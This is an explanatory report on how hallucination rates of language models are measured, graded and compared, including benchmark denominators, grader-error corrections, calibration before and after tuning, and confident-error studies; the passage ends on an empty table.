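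Drawing test prompts from conversations that users reported can favour a new model over an old one. If two equally accurate models make mistakes on different questions, the newer one will look better on a test made up of questions the older one got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol would be at this disadvantage if many of the reports concerned its answers. A fairer set would also include conversations that users had reported for the new model, but these don't exist before its release.

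Outsiders can't repeat these tests because the conversations are private. The tests also can't be usefully run on a base model, because the prompts are written for an assistant that can keep track of a conversation and, often, browse.

OpenAI has also published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, which should not be confused with the results on reported errors. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it as the score on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gives no definition. The score appears under alignment, and OpenAI's discussion of alignment describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. Since 12.2 is about three times 4.2, the figure may come from that evaluation, though the announcement does not confirm this. If so, it would cover statements such as a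 false claim to be able to open a file, not errors about history or medicine.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later back to 4.2%. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, software and test run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items. With 200 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of almost 3 points, and with 5,000 it would be about half a point. Astra's lead over Sol was large in every version of the page, but 4.2% is not a usable estimate of how often Astra gets facts wrong.

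### Why rankings differ

A model can do better than another on one hallucination test and worse on a different one. In a May 2026 snapshot of Vectara's ranking in CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 9.8%, compared with 12.0% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. The order was reversed on Anthropic's false-premise test, where *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Haiku 4.5 responded honestly to 56.7% of the questions and Opus 4.6, the version before 4.7, to 76.0%. The comparison isn't exact because the Opus versions differ, but the gap on false premises is nearly 20 points. One possible reason is that a larger model has learned more about an article's subject, which could lead it to add outside information to a summary but also help it spot a false assumption.

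Guo and Tan's results allow a cleaner comparison, since they gave the same base models all three HalluLens tests:

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA, wrong answers among questions attempted (lower is better) | 85.94% | 89.06% |
| LongWiki, precision (higher is better) | 0.408 | 0.376 |
| LongWiki, F1@32 (higher is better) | 0.306 | 0.387 |
| NonExistentRefusal, false acceptance (lower is better) | 73.35% | 94.05% |

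Llama is ahead on three of the four measures. On LongWiki, a larger share of Llama's claims had support, but Qwen produced more supported claims per answer, so it did better on the combined score. So even within one test, the ranking depends on whether the tester cares more about avoiding false claims or supplying true ones. OpenAI's production chart has a similar but smaller reversal, in which the older reasoning model o3 had slightly fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but slightly more answers with a major error.

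For the letting agency, the document test comes closest to explaining a lease, and it should include questions the lease doesn't answer. A general ranking could help the agency draw up a shortlist, but its own leases and tenants' questions would make a better final test.

### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the limit that it can no longer separate them. This happened to Vectara's first collection of 1,000 articles. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported hallucination rates on that set of 1.4% for GPT-5, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.8% for the much older GPT-4. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less than one article in 1,000, while the margin of error at such rates is about 0.7 points. Vectara replaced the set with the larger and harder one, on which many leading models score around 10%. Comparing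 the old and new figures would wrongly suggest that models had become several times less faithful. Anthropic also made its false-premise test harder for Mythos Preview, so those scores aren't comparable with the ones in earlier system cards.

Leaked questions are harder to detect. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which then answer correctly without being more reliable on other questions. This affects short factual questions most, because a model can memorize the answers. Vectara keeps its articles private partly for this reason, but outsiders then have to trust its results. They can run the open version of its detector on their own documents, though DEV.co notes that it may perform differently from the commercial version.

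Generating new questions for every run, as HalluLens and KGHaluBench do, makes memorizing a fixed list of answers useless. The drawback is that one run may happen to contain harder questions than the next. Robertson and colleagues correct for this by estimating the difficulty *D* of each question:

D = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*Q* − *E*)))

*Q* is how demanding the requested facts are, *E* is how well known the subject is, and α controls how steeply difficulty rises with the gap between them. Difficulty is 0.5 when *Q* equals *E* and increases for harder facts about more obscure subjects. The accuracy score then accounts for the questions' difficulty. A simpler way to compare two versions of one model is to generate the questions once and give both versions the same set.

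### Tests with and without search

A factual test given without a search tool measures what the model remembers and whether it recognizes the limits of its memory. If the model can search, the test measures whether it looks in the right place and correctly reports what it finds. Search turns many short questions into simple lookups, and the remaining errors are often closer to closed-domain ones, such as misreading a page. FACTS has separate parts for memory and search. OpenAI's production chart covers models with browsing on, so its rates don't apply to a customer who uses the same model through the API without a search tool.

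A model that can search the web may also come across the test's answers if they are posted publicly with the questions. Testers can block the relevant sites or inspect the pages the model opened.

The grader may have web access even when the model does not. AIgazine reports that OpenAI checked GPT-5.2's answers this way. A description that mentions "web access" should make clear whether the grader or the model had it.

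Tests that compare a model before and after tuning should normally run without search. Base models rarely know how to use a search tool (Verma's model wrote malformed queries before SFT), so a test with search would mostly measure that skill. Without search, though, a model may give outdated answers, such as naming the person who headed a company when its training data ended. A grader using current web pages will mark that answer wrong, but it is not a hallucination under HalluLens's definition, because it agrees with the training data. Questions about events with fixed dates well before the end of the training data avoid this problem.

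## Grading answers and calculating the rate

After a model answers the test questions, a grader marks the answers, and the evaluator divides the number of hallucinations by a total. Choices in both steps can change the result a lot. For example, OpenAI's figures for one small model on SimpleQA give a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on which total the evaluator divides by.

### Correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted

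OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) defines three marks and illustrates them with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response is correct if it includes his name and nothing that contradicts the reference, so one that also gives the minutes of his goals is still correct. A response that contradicts the reference is incorrect, even if the model hedges. For example, a response that names Weghorst but adds that the model thinks Virgil van Dijk scored too is incorrect. "Not attempted" covers responses that neither give the full answer nor contradict it, such as "I don't know" or a suggestion to search online.

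*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. It adds the grade "partly correct" for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly correct, while 28.0 is incorrect.

The two tests treat hedged guesses differently. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, but the response is graded "not attempted" because the model said it didn't know. Under SimpleQA's rules, the same response would probably be incorrect because the model also offered Goldman. A model that often hedges could therefore have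 a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

The rules also differ for empty responses. Jackson and colleagues treat them as not attempted, while *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) counts them as errors.

Even a single set of instructions can be inconsistent. Under the AA-Omniscience instructions, 100.2 million counts as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million counts as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. An answer of 1.75 also counts as correct for a height of 1.73 metres, although numbers are supposed to be right to the last significant figure. Evaluators who write their own rules can find such problems early by having two people grade the same few dozen answers separately and then discuss their disagreements.

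### String matching, people and language models

The simplest grader is a program that checks whether each answer exactly matches one on a list of accepted answers. Terven and colleagues graded the model Qwen3-14B this way on two public sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. A person then reviewed 150 of the responses, with ChatGPT suggesting marks. The program had marked 62 of the 150 as errors, but the reviewer judged 40 of these to be correct, 19 wrong and 3 unclear. The reviewer agreed with the program on all 64 responses it had marked correct. These results show that exact matching can make a model look much less accurate than it is, but they don't give the program's overall error rate, because the team chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases.

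A looser program could search for the reference anywhere in the response. It would accept the answer that includes the minutes of Weghorst's goals, but also the incorrect answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst". String matching is most reliable when the answer has a fixed form, such as a year.

People recognize paraphrases more easily, but they are slow and make mistakes. For SimpleQA, OpenAI kept only questions that two people had independently answered the same way. A third person then answered 1,000 of them and disagreed with the reference answer on 5.6%. OpenAI traced half of these disagreements to grading mistakes or the third person's errors, and the other half to problems with the questions, such as websites that contradict each other. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. A perfectly accurate model could therefore appear to hallucinate on some questions, and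 a difference of one or two percentage points between very accurate models may mean little.

Language models are now the usual graders, and their quality varies widely. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked dozens of models for a biography of himself, a subject on which he is the best available authority. He marked the false statements and put them on a list. Five language models then received the list and each biography, and had to find which of the listed falsehoods it contained:

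| Grader | Precision | Recall | Statements flagged per 100 real hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99% | 88% | 89 |

Precision is the share of flagged statements that were hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the grader flagged. Dividing recall by precision gives the last column. Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the right total only because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. For every 100 hallucinations, it missed 43 and wrongly flagged 36 other statements, so a developer couldn't rely on this grader to find the answers that need fixing. GPT-5.2 found many more of the hallucinations but overstated the total by about a third.

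Monperrus's graders had an easier task than most because they only had to match statements against a list of falsehoods. Graders without such a list have to know the truth or look it up. Monperrus points out that matching can't find a falsehood that isn't on the list.

For short questions, the grader normally has the reference answer. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its marks agreed with human marks more closely than those of three other models, including GPT-5, but they give no figure for the agreement. A grader may favour answers from its own model family. To reduce this bias in a separate test of office work, Artificial Analysis draws its graders from a panel of models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A grader has less room for favouritism when it only compares a short answer with a reference, but borderline answers still require judgement.

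### Correcting for grader error

Suppose that a grader flags 20% of 1,000 answers as hallucinations. Checks against human marks have shown that it catches 90% of hallucinations and passes 95% of sound answers, which means it wrongly flags the other 5%. If *h* is the true rate, then:

0.20 = 0.90*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*)

*h* = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 17.6%

About 176 of the 1,000 answers therefore contain hallucinations. The grader flags 159 of them and 41 sound answers, for a total of 200. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

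The correction can also change how two models compare. If the grader flags 10% of another model's answers, the corrected rate is 5.9%. The first model's corrected rate is then three times the second's, although its uncorrected rate is only twice as high. This assumes that the grader is equally reliable for both models. It may not be if one model writes longer or vaguer answers, so the human checks should cover both. If the observed rate is below 5%, the formula gives a negative number, and the evaluator needs a better grader.

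A simpler method is to recheck some flagged and some passed answers by hand. Suppose the grader flagged 20% of answers and passed 80%. A person rechecks 100 randomly chosen answers from each group and finds 79 hallucinations among the flagged answers and 2 among the passed ones. The estimated rate is then 0.20 × 0.79 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 17.4%. Combining the two equal samples without these weights would greatly overstate the rate.

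### The margin of error

A test covers only a sample of the questions that someone could ask. For an observed rate *p* on *n* answers, the usual 95% margin is:

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 20% of 1,000 answers are graded as hallucinations, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Correcting for grader error increases it to about 2.9 points, because the formula divides the observed rate by 0.85. Four times as many questions would halve the margin.

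That calculation treats the grader's error rates as exact, but they are also estimated from a sample. If the evaluator checked only 100 sound answers and the grader wrongly flagged 5, its long-run false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The corrected hallucination rate would then be between about 11% and 20%, a much wider range than the sampling margin. In this example, it would be better to spend time checking the grader than adding questions to the test.

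### Three totals for the same answers

Short factual questions allow at least three hallucination rates. In their web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on only 1%. These are the rates for each possible total:

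| Errors divided by | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions attempted | 54% (26/48) | 76% (75/99) |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% (26/78) | 99% (75/76) |

The newer model does better than o4-mini on every measure, but by different amounts. Its error rate is about a third of o4-mini's across all questions, and almost three quarters of o4-mini's among the questions each model attempted.

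A user deciding whether to trust an answer from GPT-5-thinking-mini needs the 54%, because the model has already answered. A company that wants to know how many false answers its customers would receive needs the 26%. The 33% describes how the model behaves when it doesn't get the right answer. All three figures apply only to questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

Publishers call all of these measures the "hallucination rate". Kalai and colleagues divide errors by all questions, HalluLens divides them by the questions attempted, and Artificial Analysis divides them by the questions not answered correctly. A rate is therefore impossible to interpret unless its denominator is stated. The best solution is to publish the numbers of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers and of unattempted questions, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

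### How AA-Omniscience works

The original AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended too much on a particular text. For example, it dropped a question about the date when the documentation for a version of Python was last modified. The team also tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour models from the same family.

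The tested model gets no documents or tools. Its instructions are to give just the answer and, if it doesn't know or needs more context, to admit this, because that is better than a wrong answer. The grader then sorts the responses into *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, and Artificial Analysis calculates:

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100(*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

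The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its total. Partly correct answers count in that total but not as errors, so the rate falls when a grader changes a mark from "incorrect" to "partly correct". The index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is a share of the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, but it is often mistaken for a share of all questions. At the test's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to 120% because they are shares of different totals. The model failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about 49% of all questions.

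The rate can even rank two models in the opposite order to their total errors. These numbers are invented, with no partly correct answers:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 25 | 5 | 83% | 45 |
| Model B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | −10 |

Model A makes fewer errors and gives far more correct answers, but its hallucination rate is more than twice as high. The rate excludes correctly answered questions, which leaves few for Model A, and it answers most of those wrongly instead of declining. If it correctly answered the five questions it now declines, its rate would rise to 100% with no new errors.

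Something similar happened with two real models, which gave nearly the same number of wrong answers but had very different hallucination rates. In the original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with 67% accuracy and an index of 43, which implies wrong answers to about 24% of the questions and a hallucination rate of about 73%. The lowest rate on that leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. A low rate alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a model.

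A different weakness of the index is that a model that abstains on every question scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for an error. A model that attempts every question and gets half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

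### Scores in October and November 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, and the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, and the index has been renamed the Net Score. Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

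The rates below for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 come from two Artificial Analysis articles, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The October article also has the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The other two rates come from the company's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

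| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

When the Gemini models don't give a fully correct answer, they nearly always abstain or give a partly correct one, while GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer 59% of the time. If Astra's accuracy were 75%, for example, it would be wrong on about 15% of all questions. A score should always include the effort setting, as the two rates for Gemini 4 Carbon show.

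The change of test version makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI's models are improving. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on the old test at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% on the new test, which has different questions and a different grader, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the newer model guesses more.

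On the current leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest Net Score, 67, with 79% accuracy. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was about 57%. That rate is calculated from only the 21% of questions that Fable did not answer correctly, about 630, so its margin of error is nearly 4 points, compared with about 1.5 points for accuracy, which uses all 3,000 questions. On a fixed test, hallucination rates become less precise as models learn more, because fewer questions are left to calculate them from.

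Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the share of missed questions without a hallucination has a weight of 5%. This can penalize a model for learning. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its Intelligence Index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14 points. Using the Net Score instead would avoid this problem.

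### Scoring with a confidence target

The penalty for an error should depend on the use. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm, but a tenant who relies on the wrong notice period may lose money. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the test instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

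This penalty makes it worthwhile to answer exactly when the model's confidence is above the target. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *q*)*t* = *q* − *t*. Answering therefore has a positive expected score when *q* is greater than *t*, and abstaining is better when *q* is less than *t*. At *t* = 0, errors carry no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy tests, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

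The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a target of two thirds. An evaluator who copied it would tell a model to abstain at 70% confidence, even though answering would earn an expected 0.70 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.1 points.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher on SimpleQA. With no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 points per 100 questions and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With a penalty of 1 point per error, they score −51 and −4, and with a penalty of 3 points, they score −201 and −56. These negative scores are all worse than the zero a model would get by abstaining on every question. GPT-5-thinking-mini takes the lead once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a confidence target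 of about 4%. However, neither model was told about these penalties when it took the test, and both might have abstained more often if they had been.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence target, *t*. AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer amounts to a target of 50%, but its instructions don't mention this. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would gain 0.2 points on average by giving it, but the instructions could reasonably lead a cautious model to abstain. Stating the target also lets evaluators run the same questions at several values of *t* and check whether the model becomes more selective as the penalty rises.

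Stating a target does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Terven and colleagues use an equivalent score, in which a correct answer scores 1 − *t* and an error scores −*t*. They told Qwen3-14B to answer TriviaQA questions only when its confidence was above a stated target, either 65% or 85%. The model answered 79% of the questions and, by exact matching, got 43% of those answers wrong. Its average score was −0.14, worse than if it had never answered.

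The team did better with a separate model trained to decide which answers to show. It showed answers to 31% of the TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, for an average score of 0.04. On NQ-Open, which it had not been trained on, it scored −0.012, slightly worse than abstaining on everything. The score rose to −0.004 when the team used the human reviewer's marks, where available, instead of the program's, so part of the shortfall came from exact matching.

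## Comparing a model before and after tuning

To measure how tuning changes a model's hallucination rate, a tester has to run the base model and the tuned model on the same questions, because the tuned model's rate alone doesn't show whether or how tuning changed it. The main difficulty is that the two models normally get different kinds of prompt, so a careless comparison measures the effect of the prompts as well as the training.

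### Three conditions

The two models should be a matched pair, meaning the developer trained the tuned model from the same version of the base model used in the comparison. For example, the assistant Zephyr was trained from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B, so comparing it with version 0.3 would mix the effect of tuning with the effect of a newer base model.

Both models should answer the same questions, with the software always picking the most probable token so that random sampling doesn't add differences. The tester runs three conditions:

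| Condition | Model | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base | A few solved questions, then the real one |
| 2 | Tuned | Exactly the same text as in condition 1 |
| 3 | Tuned | The same text inside the chat template |

Any difference between conditions 1 and 2 comes from the training, and any difference between conditions 2 and 3 comes from the template. Hardly anyone uses an assistant without its template, so condition 3 best reflects what users experience. But a tester who skips condition 2 can't separate the effects of the training and the template.

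The base model needs the solved questions to show that a short answer is expected. The tuned model could do without them, but it should get them too, because a different prompt alone can change answers. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, collected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different prompts. The three models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, got between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. Even a prompt asking for truthful and accurate answers led Llama-3.1-8B to change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which is correct, to the arctic fox. The changes could only be for the worse because the models had already answered all these questions correctly, but on a full test some wrong answers would also become right.

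One of the solved questions can have "I don't know" as its answer, to give the base model an example of abstaining. The number of such examples probably affects how often both models abstain, so the tester should keep it the same in all three conditions and report it.

### A paired test

The grader should mark each response as right, wrong or an abstention, and the tester should then compare the marks question by question. These are invented results for 1,000 questions:

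| | Tuned: right | Tuned: wrong | Tuned: abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: right | 420 | 90 | 40 | 550 |
| Base: wrong | 30 | 320 | 50 | 400 |
| Base: abstained | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 455 | 440 | 105 | 1,000 |

The base model gave 400 wrong answers and the tuned model gave 440. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester needs only the questions that one model got wrong and the other didn't. There are 120 questions that were wrong only after tuning (90 + 30) and 80 that were wrong only before (30 + 50). If tuning had no overall effect on errors, these 200 questions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

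(120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8.0

A value at least this high would occur by chance about once in 200 tests (p ≈ 0.005). The increase in errors is 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 2.8 points. Treating the results as two unrelated samples of 1,000 answers would give p ≈ 0.07, which most researchers would not count as clear evidence of a difference. The paired test is more sensitive because it excludes the 320 questions that were too hard for both models.

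The full table also shows changes that don't appear in the error count. Abstentions doubled, and 40 of the new ones were on questions the model had answered correctly before tuning. Among the questions each model attempted, the error rate rose 7 points, from 42% to 49%, compared with 4 points across all questions. If the tester had marked abstentions as wrong, the increase across all questions would have been 9.5 points, partly because the tuned model abstained more often.

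### Expected calibration error

Tuning can also change how confident a model is in its answers. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, typically ten groups that each cover 10 percentage points, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

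Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that fall into three of the groups:

| Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 30 | 65% | 60% | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 20 | 35% | 40% | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so the last group adds to the error even though the model was underconfident there. A plot of accuracy against confidence shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident in each group.

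A model that is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This model's Brier score would be 0.24, while a model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

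A tester can use a paired bootstrap to compare the ECE of the two models. McNemar's test doesn't work here because ECE is a single figure for the whole set of questions. The tester draws questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then calculates both models' ECE on the sample and records the difference. After 1,000 rounds, the range of the middle 95% of the differences gives the margin of error.

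### Calibration in six pairs of models

In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known early comparison, plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after tuning. The base model was well calibrated and the tuned model was much less so. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that researchers who later studied this effect tested tuned models only in the chat format. This left open whether the training or the chat template caused the change.

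Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the three conditions on six pairs of open models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They took a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. These are the calibration errors:

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
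| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The higher ECE means that the models' confidence matched their accuracy much less closely after tuning.

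The averages hide large differences between models. The template had almost no effect on the small Qwen model's calibration error, but it increased the larger Llama model's error slightly more than tuning did. Some of the template's effect may be due to wording, because the two prompts introduced the question differently.

The base model and the tuned model without the template got the same prompts, without solved questions, so unequal prompts can't explain the 13.1-point difference. In the template condition, the team started the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which kept the model from writing a word such as "Sure" where the letter should be. The main limitation is that the models had to choose one of four options and could not abstain, so the results measure confidence in that choice and don't give a hallucination rate.

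The team also asked the models about their confidence in three ways: whether an answer was true, what percentage chance it had of being correct, and how confident they were in words from "very low" to "very high". Every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model by all three methods, with and without the template. But the base models were also poor at stating percentages, with calibration errors between 0.17 and 0.52. The claim that base models are well calibrated applies mainly to the probabilities they assign to answers.

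A tuned model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose turn the answer appears in. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with a given answer, either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when it was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the increase was 8 to 22 points. An evaluator who asks a model to rate its own answers should therefore put them in the user's turn in every condition, or at least report which turn they were in.

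### Confident errors in five pairs

Wrong answers do more harm when the model is confident, because software that sends only uncertain answers to a person for checking will let the confident ones through. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident wrong answers in five pairs of open models on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. A program searched each response for the reference answer or a known alternative name.

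They defined a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

They called an answer confident if this figure was at least 0.95. A three-token name passes even if the model gives the whole name a probability of only 0.86, because the cube root of 0.86 is 0.951.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the base model and the second is for the tuned model with its template. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

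| Model | All errors | Confident errors | Increase in confident errors | Share of confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48% → 58% | 97 → 1,366 | 14 times | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% → 62% | 50 → 1,768 | 35 times | 97% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% → 54% | 38 → 596 | 16 times | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 42% → 52% | 56 → 560 | 10 times | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49% → 57% | 104 → 2,061 | 20 times | 96% → 77% |

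After tuning, Mistral-7B's errors of all kinds rose from 48% to 58% of the questions, while its confident errors rose from 0.4% to 6.1%. The 14-fold rise in confident errors therefore does not show that tuning made the model hallucinate 14 times as often. Nearly nine in ten of the tuned model's errors were still below the confidence threshold. The multiples are so large partly because the base models rarely reached 95% confidence, whether they were right or wrong.

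The last column is more useful to someone who wants to rely on the threshold. If a company published only Mistral-7B's confident answers, the base model would answer about 11% of the questions and get 4% of those answers wrong. The tuned model would answer about 25% of the questions and get a quarter of those answers wrong. Raising the threshold would help only a little. When Huang and colleagues dropped the least certain fifth of the tuned model's confident answers, the share of correct answers rose by about 3 percentage points.

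The tuned Mistral-7B repeated 68% of its confident errors when asked the same questions again with moderate randomness in the choice of tokens, so most of these errors were not due to chance in a single run.

### How far the confident-error figures can be trusted

Abstentions graded as errors can't explain the rise in confident errors. The program that graded the answers had no separate mark for abstentions, so it would presumably count "I don't know" as an error. This could be a serious flaw, since a model that abstains with high confidence is behaving well. However, two people checked 500 of the confident errors and found that 493 were real falsehoods, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. In another of the study's experiments, abstentions and hedges made up at most 0.8% of four tuned models' responses to ordinary prompts.

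The figures for all errors are less certain than those for confident errors, because reviewers checked only the confident ones. String matching can be accurate on short answers. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 responses that exact matching had marked as hallucinations and found only one that was essentially correct. However, most of the rejected answers that Terven and colleagues reviewed were correct.

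Unequal prompts are a larger problem. Huang and colleagues gave the base models an instruction and two solved questions, but gave the tuned models only the instruction. The solved questions could have helped the base models, so the fall in accuracy may not come from tuning. To find out, Huang and colleagues would have had to give the tuned models the same two solved questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave both versions the same prompt and found that accuracy rose after tuning, but they used multiple-choice questions, which are a different task.

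They did run the tuned models without the template, and say that the prompt was identical to the base model's. According to their appendix, though, it had neither the instruction nor the examples, only the question between a "Q:" and an "A:". These are the numbers of confident errors in that experiment:

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
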